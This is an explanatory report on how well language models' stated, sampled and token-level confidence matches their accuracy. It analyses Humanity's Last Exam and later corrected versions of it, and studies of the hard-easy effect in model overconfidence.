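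Each multiple-choice dataset contributed 250 questions and 10,000 responses per model, with the two parts of ARC counted separately. The three arithmetic datasets had no options to judge, so they contributed 2,500 responses each. That makes 57,500 responses per model and 690,000 for all twelve, minus 5,000 that the researchers cut by halving the GPQA run for one expensive model.

### Judging options instead of choosing an answer

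This experiment measures calibration across the 40 judgments, but a student who asks the question wants to know how likely "luster" is to be right. The two can differ a lot because many wrong options are easy to reject. Suppose a model always rejects two absurd options and is unanimous about the other two, but on half the questions it accepts the wrong one and rejects the right one. All four verdicts are right on half the questions and only two are right on the rest, so 75% of its judgments are right at a consistency of 1, a gap of 25 points. But its chosen answer is right only 50% of the time, so the gap for the student is 50 points.

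The way responses are counted also favors consistency over the other signals. If ten verdicts on an option split seven to three and the majority is right, seven right responses are counted at a confidence of 0.7 and three wrong ones at 0.3. If the majority is wrong, the seven are wrong and the three are right. So if a share *a* of such majorities is right, accuracy is *a* at 0.7 and 1 − *a* at 0.3. The lower half of the reliability diagram therefore mirrors the upper half, and an even split always falls on the diagonal.

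A model's majority answers might be right 75% of the time, whether the majority is narrow or unanimous. Consistency would then not help anyone decide which majorities to trust, but the diagram would still rise from 25% accuracy on the left to 75% on the right. Anyone who has drawn ten samples will presumably follow the majority, so only the right half of the diagram is relevant to them. Verbalized confidence does not get this built-in rise, because the model states a number for each response separately.

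This doesn't overturn the result, because consistency also did well on the arithmetic datasets, which have no absurd options to reject. Stray minority answers do still count there as separate responses with low confidence, however, and consistency's lead on the multiple-choice sets is probably somewhat inflated.

### Token probabilities after instruction tuning

The first experiment was a larger version of a test in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the base model's letter probabilities were well calibrated and the tuned model's were much worse. Müller and colleagues saw the same deterioration in open models, though to very different degrees. More consistently, tuned models tended to put nearly all their probability on one letter, where a base model might spread it over the four as 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. A few Mistral models were exceptions.

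A likely reason lies in what the two kinds of training reward. Suppose the evidence in the training text leaves a 60% chance that the answer is A and a 40% chance that it is B. Text prediction penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If p is the probability of A, the expected penalty is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.6, so honest probabilities are optimal. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers that a model produces. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is 0.52 at p = 0.6 and rises to 0.6 at p = 1, so the best policy is always to answer A. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give this explanation in brief: the objectives of reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules.

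The explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence is observational. Müller and colleagues compared models that companies had already released, and a company changes many things between a base model and its assistant. Their choice of prompt also suited the tuned models better. They tried four wordings and kept the one that, averaged over all models, put the most probability on the letters A to D. With that wording, the letters received 99% of the probability in tuned models but 24% in base models. Another wording would have raised the base models' share to 59%. The researchers rescaled the four letter probabilities to add up to 1, so a base model's confidence often came from a small part of its distribution. Confidence in tuned models clearly clusters near 100%, but these limitations make it hard to say exactly how much tuning worsens calibration.

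Reasoning before answering improved calibration in some model families but not in others. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral still put nearly all the probability on one answer letter. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models seemed to weigh several options, and their probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect the companies' training methods, because the differences followed the provider rather than model size or architecture, but this is a guess based on six reasoning models from four providers. Magistral's result is also doubtful because the model often failed to stop reasoning. The researchers had to cut it off after 4,096 tokens and insert a sentence telling it to answer.

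### How a collapsed distribution gets a low ECE

If a model gives every answer nearly the same confidence c, and its accuracy is a, its ECE is |c − a|. With c at 0.98, the ECE is 0.08 on an easy dataset where the model is right 90% of the time and 0.48 on a hard one where it is right half the time. Müller and colleagues show diagrams for two real models. The one whose confidence is not meaningfully related to correctness has the lower ECE, and its AUROC is only slightly lower than the other's.

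They report that the ECE of letter probabilities is higher on questions that need reasoning than on factual ones, and conclude that token probabilities are reliable for recall and overconfident for reasoning. But if a tuned model's probabilities stay near 100%, its ECE would rise simply because accuracy falls on harder questions. The base models are a better test of the claim because their probabilities are more spread out.

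The formula also implies that if a model's confidence hardly changes across datasets, its ECE should fall by one point for every point of accuracy it gains, and the correlation between the two should be close to −1. Mei and colleagues measured this correlation for the verbalized confidence of four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, on five datasets that included ARC, MMLU and GPQA. It was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, nearly −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So for three of the four models, comparing calibration errors across datasets would have shown little more than comparing accuracies.

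A model with flat confidence can even rank first on calibration. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, GPT-4o had the best expected calibration error (ECE) because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

### Verbalized confidence, P(True) and consistency on long answers

When Müller and colleagues asked the models for the probability that each long answer was correct, most gave only a few values, nearly all high. Among the instruction-tuned models, these numbers had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The reasoning models did a little better, and the gpt-oss models did best, particularly on GPQA and SciBench. These models' letter probabilities had collapsed, so a model's stated probabilities can evidently reflect uncertainty that its token probabilities no longer show.

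This conclusion applies to only one prompt, which the researchers took from Tian and colleagues, whose results varied greatly with the wording. A better prompt might help, though perhaps less than it used to. Mei and colleagues tried four prompt styles, including one that asks for five candidate answers, and found that the choice mattered much less for reasoning models than it had for earlier models.

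P(True) failed in much the same way as the letter probabilities. In several models it was almost always near 1, possibly because generating an argument for an answer biases a model toward judging that answer true. Claim-conditioned probability was instead too low, because it shrinks with length, like the raw probability of a whole answer. If every token scored 0.999, an answer of average length would get 0.75 on SVAMP and 0.09 on GPQA.

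Consistency was the exception, since answers that recurred in most of the samples were usually right in both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic datasets. The samples varied more on GPQA and SciBench, where the models made more mistakes. Measuring consistency on SciBench relied on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to decide which answers were equivalent, such as 0.5 m and 50 cm. The researchers checked their use of model judges by giving 10,000 responses to three of them, which agreed on 97.7%. But those responses were to MMLU questions, where a judge only has to recognize a verdict of correct or incorrect, and grouping numbers with units is harder.

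Other comparisons also favor agreement, though they use different versions of it and seldom find it well calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested GPT-4o on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The ECE was 0.37 for both verbalized confidence and a measure based on token probabilities, and 0.30 for a measure based on whether the model's judgments agree under different assumptions. Combining the token-probability and agreement measures gave an ECE of 0.33, worse than agreement alone. In contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested one open model on four question-answering tasks, found that a hybrid of token probability and consistency gave the most reliable confidence overall, improving both calibration and discrimination.

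*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 16 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The models answered directly, without reasoning first. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another. The table gives some results for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on trivia.

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
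| Deg (similarity of sampled answers) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ecc (distance of samples from their center) | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Deg is useful for ranking answers, but its ECE of 0.50 is very poor. The last row also shows that a low ECE can be misleading. Ecc has the lowest ECE of all 16 methods, but its AUROC is below 0.5, so it usually gives a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

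### Why reasoning changes what consistency measures

A model that reasons first can arrive at an answer by many routes. If r stands for one chain of reasoning, the probability of answer a to question x is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

The probability of the final letter, P(a | x, r), is conditional on the reasoning chain r, so it doesn't reflect how often other chains lead to a different answer. If seven chains in ten lead to A and three to B, and each gives its own letter a probability of 0.99, the letter probability is 0.99 even when the answer is B. Repeated sampling draws a new chain for each answer, so it estimates P(a | x), which is about 0.7 for A.

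Consistency should therefore lose much of its advantage when a tuned model answers without reasoning first. If the model puts 0.99 on A, nearly all its samples will be A, so its consistency will be about as extreme as its letter probability. Müller and colleagues did not test this, because they measured letter probabilities mostly on immediate answers and consistency only on long ones. This effect may partly explain the high calibration errors that Ou and colleagues found for Qwen3-1.7B, although that model is also much smaller than any of those that gave the long answers.

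Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) tested semantic calibration by sampling short answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and comparing each group's frequency with its accuracy. Base models were calibrated in this sense when they answered directly or in a single sentence, but step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration, and so did instruction tuning. Müller and colleagues, who discuss this work, nevertheless found consistency to be reliable in tuned models that reason step by step.

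The two studies' findings may conflict less than they appear to. Consistency can be a tuned model's best confidence signal and still overestimate its accuracy. The mirrored points in the multiple-choice diagrams also make consistency look better than it would if only the majority answer counted. But the studies used different models and questions. Resolving the disagreement would require testing the same models with and without reasoning and scoring one chosen answer per question.

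### Models that review their own reasoning

Sampling many solutions takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could detect an unreliable solution by rereading it. Mei and colleagues tested this with GPQA and two sets of general questions, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The model first answered and gave a confidence. In a new session, it read its reasoning and gave a second confidence, but could not change the answer. One question was in what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The correct answer was 1969, but the model inferred 1961 from the two artists' biographies, with 75% confidence. On review, it described this reasoning as based on inexact guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

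A neutral request to reconsider slightly raised the average ECE, while asking the model to look for flaws lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. Hiding the original confidence also led to more cautious estimates, which helped on the harder datasets and slightly hurt on StrategyQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four models before any review, became more overconfident.

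It isn't clear how much self-knowledge is involved. A model told to find flaws will usually find some and lower its confidence. If the model is overconfident, lowering confidence across all answers reduces ECE, even if it falls equally for right and wrong ones. Showing that the review identifies errors would require a rise in AUROC, but Mei and colleagues report only accuracy and calibration errors.

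They also varied how long o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason before answering. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must also have risen by about five points, because otherwise the ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, more reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers, and the ECE rose by more than the small gain in accuracy.

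### When consistency must fail

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) names the assumption behind all the sampling methods, that agreement among a model's outputs can stand in for confidence. The assumption holds when errors differ from one attempt to the next. It fails when the model has learned something false and repeats the same error. Suppose a model has learned the wrong formula for 15% of the problems in a test and solves the rest correctly every time. All its answers have a consistency of 1, but only 85% are right, and consistency can't identify the wrong ones. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten wouldn't help, because more samples only give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer.

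Consistency measures how much a model's responses vary, so it also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Near zero, the samples are almost identical and consistency is close to 1 for every answer, right or wrong. Müller and colleagues used a fixed temperature and argue that trying others would add little, since temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary. That argument may be fair for verbalized confidence, but it doesn't hold for consistency.

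Ten samples give only a rough measure of consistency. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's consistency will be between 0.4 and 0.9 in the great majority of sets of ten. The datasets are also small. An arithmetic dataset of 250 questions, spread over ten levels of consistency, has about 25 questions per level. At a level where half the answers are right, the accuracy is then uncertain by about 20 points either way. The general pattern across many models and datasets is much more reliable than any single diagram.

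The long-answer experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025 with about 8 to 120 billion parameters. Its results don't show whether consistency works as well for today's best commercial models. Those models are far more accurate, and the errors they still make may be the kind that recur in every sample.

Finding out would take many tokens. At the average length of 2,403 tokens, the 40 responses to one GPQA question total about 96,000 tokens. For the Qwen3 reasoning model, which averaged 6,827, they total about 273,000. Asking the question in the normal way would take only ten responses, or about 24,000 tokens at the average length.

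## What does Humanity's Last Exam show, and how much is due to its questions?

Even strong commercial models get many questions wrong on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and its results include how confident the models said they were. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025. At first, every model was wrong on most questions and highly confident in most of its answers. The most accurate models now have much lower calibration errors, but few of these are small.

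Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the exam itself. The organizers kept only questions that the models of the time had failed, and many of the official answers are wrong or disputed. Correcting the faults that reviewers could fix lowers the calibration error by 7 to 10 points, but most of the error remains.

### How the organizers chose the questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The rest covers computer science, engineering, the humanities and other subjects. The overall calibration error therefore depends more on the mathematics questions than on those in any science. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the others require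 a short, exact answer. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds' tails supports.

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models first failed on it, either by getting a short-answer question wrong or by doing no better than chance on a multiple-choice one. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

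Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organizers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, Scale AI offered rewards to people who found major errors. The organizers also looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

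### How the exam records confidence

The prompt tells the model to write an explanation, then its answer, then a confidence from 0% to 100%. Because the confidence comes last, it applies to that answer. The exam uses one standard prompt, so it does not show how much the results depend on the prompt's wording.

Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence from each response and compares the answer with the key. Scale Labs warns that a different judge might decide borderline cases differently, such as when a numerical answer is slightly imprecise. The judge also has instructions to record 100% confidence when a response gives none, so a model that leaves it out will look more overconfident than it is.

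The calibration score is the RMS error defined earlier, in percentage points. The code sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into groups of about 100, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. At 50% accuracy, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about five points, because the number of right answers in a group of 100 typically varies by about five.

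### Scores from early 2025 to late 2026

In early 2025, every model that Phan and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 70. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had an error of 89. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error, 73, and answered 8.5% of the text-only questions correctly.

By late 2026 the leaderboard had 55 entries, with a top accuracy of 54.8%. The table shows six. Its last column gives the approximate calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. That error equals the share of answers the model gets wrong.

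| Place on the leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.80% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.50% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.44% | 51 | 54 |
| 20 | 20.32% | 34 | 80 |
| 22 | 19.20% | 39 | 81 |
| 55 | 2.72% | 89 | 97 |

Much of the decline in calibration error since 2025 reflects higher accuracy. From the bottom of the table to the top, the error of a model that was always certain would fall from 97 to 45 through higher accuracy alone. The actual errors fall by about as much, from 89 to 39. Errors are also lower at higher accuracy on the full leaderboard, ranging from 69 to 89 among the 22 entries below 10% accuracy and from 20 to 57 among the 11 entries above 30% that have a listed error. Two other entries above 30%, including Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1%, have no listed error.

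Accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration error between second and third place, though. The two entries answered almost exactly the same share of questions correctly, but the second has an error of 20 and the third 51. Average overconfidence is never larger than the RMS error, so the second entry's average confidence was at most about 67%. The third entry's error is close to that of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. The 31-point gap is far too large to be chance, and both entries were tested on the same questions, so it must come from the models or from how the testers ran them.

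The 22nd-place entry has the same calibration error as the leader but was right only about a third as often. Both are probably overconfident, in which case the weaker model must have stated much lower confidence. Its average confidence can't have been above about 58%. A low place on the leaderboard, which ranks entries by accuracy, therefore doesn't imply that a model is unusually confident in its wrong answers.

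### Questions that models had already failed

The filter can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the 200 questions it missed, and the model repeats its answers with the same confidence, its accuracy will be 0% and it will look overconfident by 80 percentage points.

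The example assumes that the model repeats all its mistakes. If the mistakes were instead bad luck, and the model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on a new attempt, it would get about 160 of the 200 right the second time and look calibrated. GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter the questions, and its score of 2.7% on the finished exam suggests that it mostly repeated its mistakes, so its result is close to the example.

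This filtering makes the early results hard to interpret. GPT-4o stated high confidence in answers that were almost all wrong, but its confidence could not account for the removal of questions it would get right. If it had been right on most of the similar questions that contributors submitted, high confidence would have been reasonable on that larger set. Checking this would require its confidence on the roughly 57,000 submissions that failed the filter as well as on those that passed.

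Later models had no part in the filter, so the organizers could not select the questions by those models' own mistakes. Suppose a newer model would also get 800 of the 1,000 questions right at 80% confidence. The result on the 200 selected questions depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the older model's:

| The newer model's 200 mistakes | Right on the 200 selected questions | Apparent overconfidence |
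|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the older model's | 160 (80%) | 0 points |
| 120 of them on the selected questions | 80 (40%) | 40 points |
| Exactly the same as the older model's | 0 | 80 points |

Real models probably fall somewhere in the middle. They learn from much of the same text and share some misconceptions, so a question that misled one model is more likely than average to mislead the next. As models improve, however, they solve many of the questions that earlier models got wrong. A newer model may also report lower confidence on obscure questions, and then even a very hard set need not make it look overconfident. The second entry on the leaderboard, for example, got more than half of these questions wrong but had a calibration error of only 20.

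### Wrong answers in the key

The filter also increased the proportion of questions with wrong official answers. If a model answers such a question correctly, it is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers and that a model knows the correct answer to 80% of the questions. It misses 190 of the 950 questions whose official answers are correct. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, because it would have to give the same wrong answer as the official one to be marked right. So about 240 questions go on to human review, and about 50 of them, or 21%, have wrong official answers, up from 5% of the submissions.

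The review removed some of these questions but not all. In July 2025 FutureHouse, the research organization that built LAB-Bench, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both outside experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* (The Decoder) adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

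An answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. Phan and colleagues point out that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research experience, which a literature search may not cover. They ran their own review with several experts per question and found a disagreement rate of 15.4% across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the 18% would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

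The dispute is thus partly about how much evidence it takes to call an answer wrong. Even the lower estimates matter for calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is really right 90% of the time, but a fifth of the keys are wrong. If wrong keys are equally common among its right and wrong answers, and it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its measured accuracy is

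$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.72.$$

If 20% of the answer keys were wrong, a well-calibrated model with a true accuracy of 90% would look 18 points overconfident. At a true accuracy of 50%, it would look only 10 points overconfident, because a wrong key doesn't lower the score when the model's answer is wrong anyway. Wrong keys therefore distort the measured calibration of a strong model more than that of a weak one.

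By the same formula, if 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong, the top leaderboard entry's measured accuracy of 54.8% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 65%. Wrong keys would account for about 10 points of the model's overconfidence. This rough estimate probably overstates the share of wrong keys, because it treats every expert disagreement as an error. But it also assumes that wrong keys are no more common where the model is right, which the filter gives good reason to doubt.

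### How much does correcting the exam help?

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions and tested models on the original and corrected versions. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. This process confirmed 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts settled on a final version. The team revised 1,143 questions this way and left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

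More than 668 of the official answers may be right, because many of the revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which is not used in marking. The reviewers also labeled a question uncertain when they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle it. They attempted revisions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so the uncertain group includes many questions from engineering and the humanities.

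The reviewers revised answers most often because the official answer was incorrect. In one medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The official answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, but the reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Zhai and colleagues tested the models five times on each text-only question. The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error, before and after correction. The "revised questions" are only those where the reviewers changed the question itself or its official answer.

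| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
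| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

Across all questions, accuracy rose by about 8 to 12 points, and calibration error fell by 7 to 10. For most models, this accuracy gain was about 26% of the gain on the revised questions alone, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a correction that could affect the score. On the revised questions, the improvement was largest in physics and in biology and medicine.

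When the answer key was corrected, calibration error fell by almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. For GPT-5.2, the sum of the two was about 78 before and 79 after. This is expected if the models' confidence stayed the same while more of their answers were marked right. Correcting the key cannot affect their confidence, because the models are not given the key.

Correcting the text of faulty questions, however, raised the models' average confidence by 1.8 to 11.1 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that low confidence could therefore help to find flawed questions. It might help with ambiguous or incomplete wording, but not with a clear question whose official answer is wrong. In that case, a better warning sign is agreement among models on another answer, which *From Small to Large* uses.

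After the corrections, the models still have calibration errors of 32 to 63. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest error, with an accuracy of about 47%. Faulty questions therefore account for a noticeable part of the models' measured overconfidence, but not most of it. Because 689 questions are still uncertain, more corrections might lower the errors further.

The corrections could also make the models look better than they are. Models helped to identify suspicious questions and suggested repairs, and the prompt for one of these repair steps included earlier model responses. Experts made the final decisions, but they may sometimes have accepted a plausible wrong answer that the models share. One possible sign of this is that, after correction, GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of the revised questions correctly, compared with 43.3% of all questions. Most of the other models also did better on the revised questions.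 But the filter would produce the same pattern, because fairly easy questions could pass it only if their answer keys were wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, experts would need to check the revised answers without seeing any model's output.

### Newer versions of the exam

Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows every true answer scores about 85%. To address this limit, the Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that it updates in response to criticism. Scale Labs describes the September 17, 2026 release as the result of a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The release also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the organizers' private reserve.

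These two changes could have opposite effects on calibration. Correcting the keys should lower the measured error, as it did in HLE-Verified. Replacing easy questions may raise it, particularly if "easy" means that current models usually get them right. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right. If the organizers replace 20 of the questions it got right with 20 that it gets wrong at the same confidence, its accuracy falls to 40% and it looks 20 points overconfident. A model that recognizes the new questions as harder could reduce this gap by lowering its confidence. So a change in calibration error between the original exam and HLE-Rolling need not reflect any change in the model.

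A smaller version, HLE-Diamond, appeared on September 22, 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index of model ability. Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80.2% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. At 80.2% accuracy, even a model that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 20, equal to the lowest on the late-2026 leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores HLE-Diamond on accuracy alone, so its results do not show how confident these models are in their wrong answers.

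## Does overconfidence depend on difficulty and on the model?

Humanity's Last Exam is hard for every model, so its results don't show how the same models would do on easier questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models tests of different difficulty. The models were overconfident by nine percentage points on average, but they were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect, though some of it may be a statistical artifact. Overconfidence also differs a great deal between models, even when they are equally accurate.

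### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results. They tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned briefly and wrote a probability for every option. They took the highest probability as the model's confidence.

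Across all the tests, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The table averages the published results of the eleven models on each test.

| Test | Task | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
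| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of tests, and would have been smaller with more questions like those in SciQ, the only science test of the six.

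The LSAT-AR average combines two very different groups of models. Four answered 95% to 97% of the puzzles correctly, and the other seven only 29% to 45%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 had almost the same average confidence, 81% and 82%, but Sonnet was right 42% of the time and o3 97%. Their confidence did not reflect how much harder the test was for Sonnet. The sample is small because the researchers kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, 86 of 230.

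### How noise can produce the same pattern

Michael and colleagues think regression to the mean is the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. They draw on research into human judgment, including a 1994 paper by Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu on how error in judgments can produce overconfidence and underconfidence at once.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce the effect. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two groups. It gives 70% confidence in every answer and gets 90 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones right, which is 70% overall. When the groups are scored separately, the model looks underconfident by 20 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones. Yet 70% was the best confidence it could have given with the information it had.

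Real models can usually tell something about difficulty, so their confidence does change, but by less than their accuracy. Suppose that confidence falls by b points for every point that accuracy a falls, and that the two are equal at accuracy m. Then

$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-b)(m-a).$$

With b = 0.5 and m = 80%, the model is underconfident by 8 points on a test where it gets 96% right and overconfident by 10 points on one where it gets 60% right. Any b below 1 produces a hard-easy effect, regardless of why b is below 1.

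Confidence also can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 96% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 4 points, but it can be underconfident by much more. SciQ is so easy for these models that it could hardly have shown overconfidence.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that the difficulty of each question is apparent to the model. A typical question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model estimates his age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within five years of the truth. In other versions the margin is 1, 10 or 20 years, which changes the difficulty but not the subject.

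The true probability comes from US life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age. Let qᵢ be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. Suppose for simplicity that a person who has reached 90 has a 20% chance of dying at each age they reach. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers deaths at 90, 91 and 92, so its probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.488. A calibrated model would state about 49% confidence.

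Every model except the smallest Llama guessed right 53% to 55% of the time, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would average. The models therefore differed mostly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was right 53% of the time and its stated confidence was 80%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right 54.5% of the time and its stated confidence was 53%.

The hard-easy effect appeared here too. Average confidence was too high with a margin of one year (34.2%, against a true probability of 9.6%) and too low with a margin of 20 years (80.5%, against 92%).

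This answers the objection illustrated by the 200 questions. The margin is in the prompt, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence. Luck doesn't affect the accuracy either, because the researchers calculated it.

But LifeEval doesn't rule out noise in the stated confidence as a cause. Errors equally likely to be too high or too low would mostly cancel over the nearly 200 questions at each margin, but errors can't be symmetrical near the ends of the scale. If the true probability is 10%, a model can state a figure that is 80 points too high but not one that is 80 points too low. Erratic numbers would therefore average too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Asking each question many times would show how erratic the numbers are, but the study used one response per question. Michael and colleagues don't claim to have excluded this explanation, and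 they attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The cause makes little difference to a user who sees 34% when the true probability is about 10%.

Some models hardly show the effect. When the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, overconfidence grew by about 10 points in Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely changed. It grew by 6 points in GPT-4o, 1.8 in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.5 in DeepSeek-R1. The average increase was 7.3 points for chat models and 1.7 for reasoning models.

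Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A model that reviewed the responses found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses but only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's, so memorization is unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so well.

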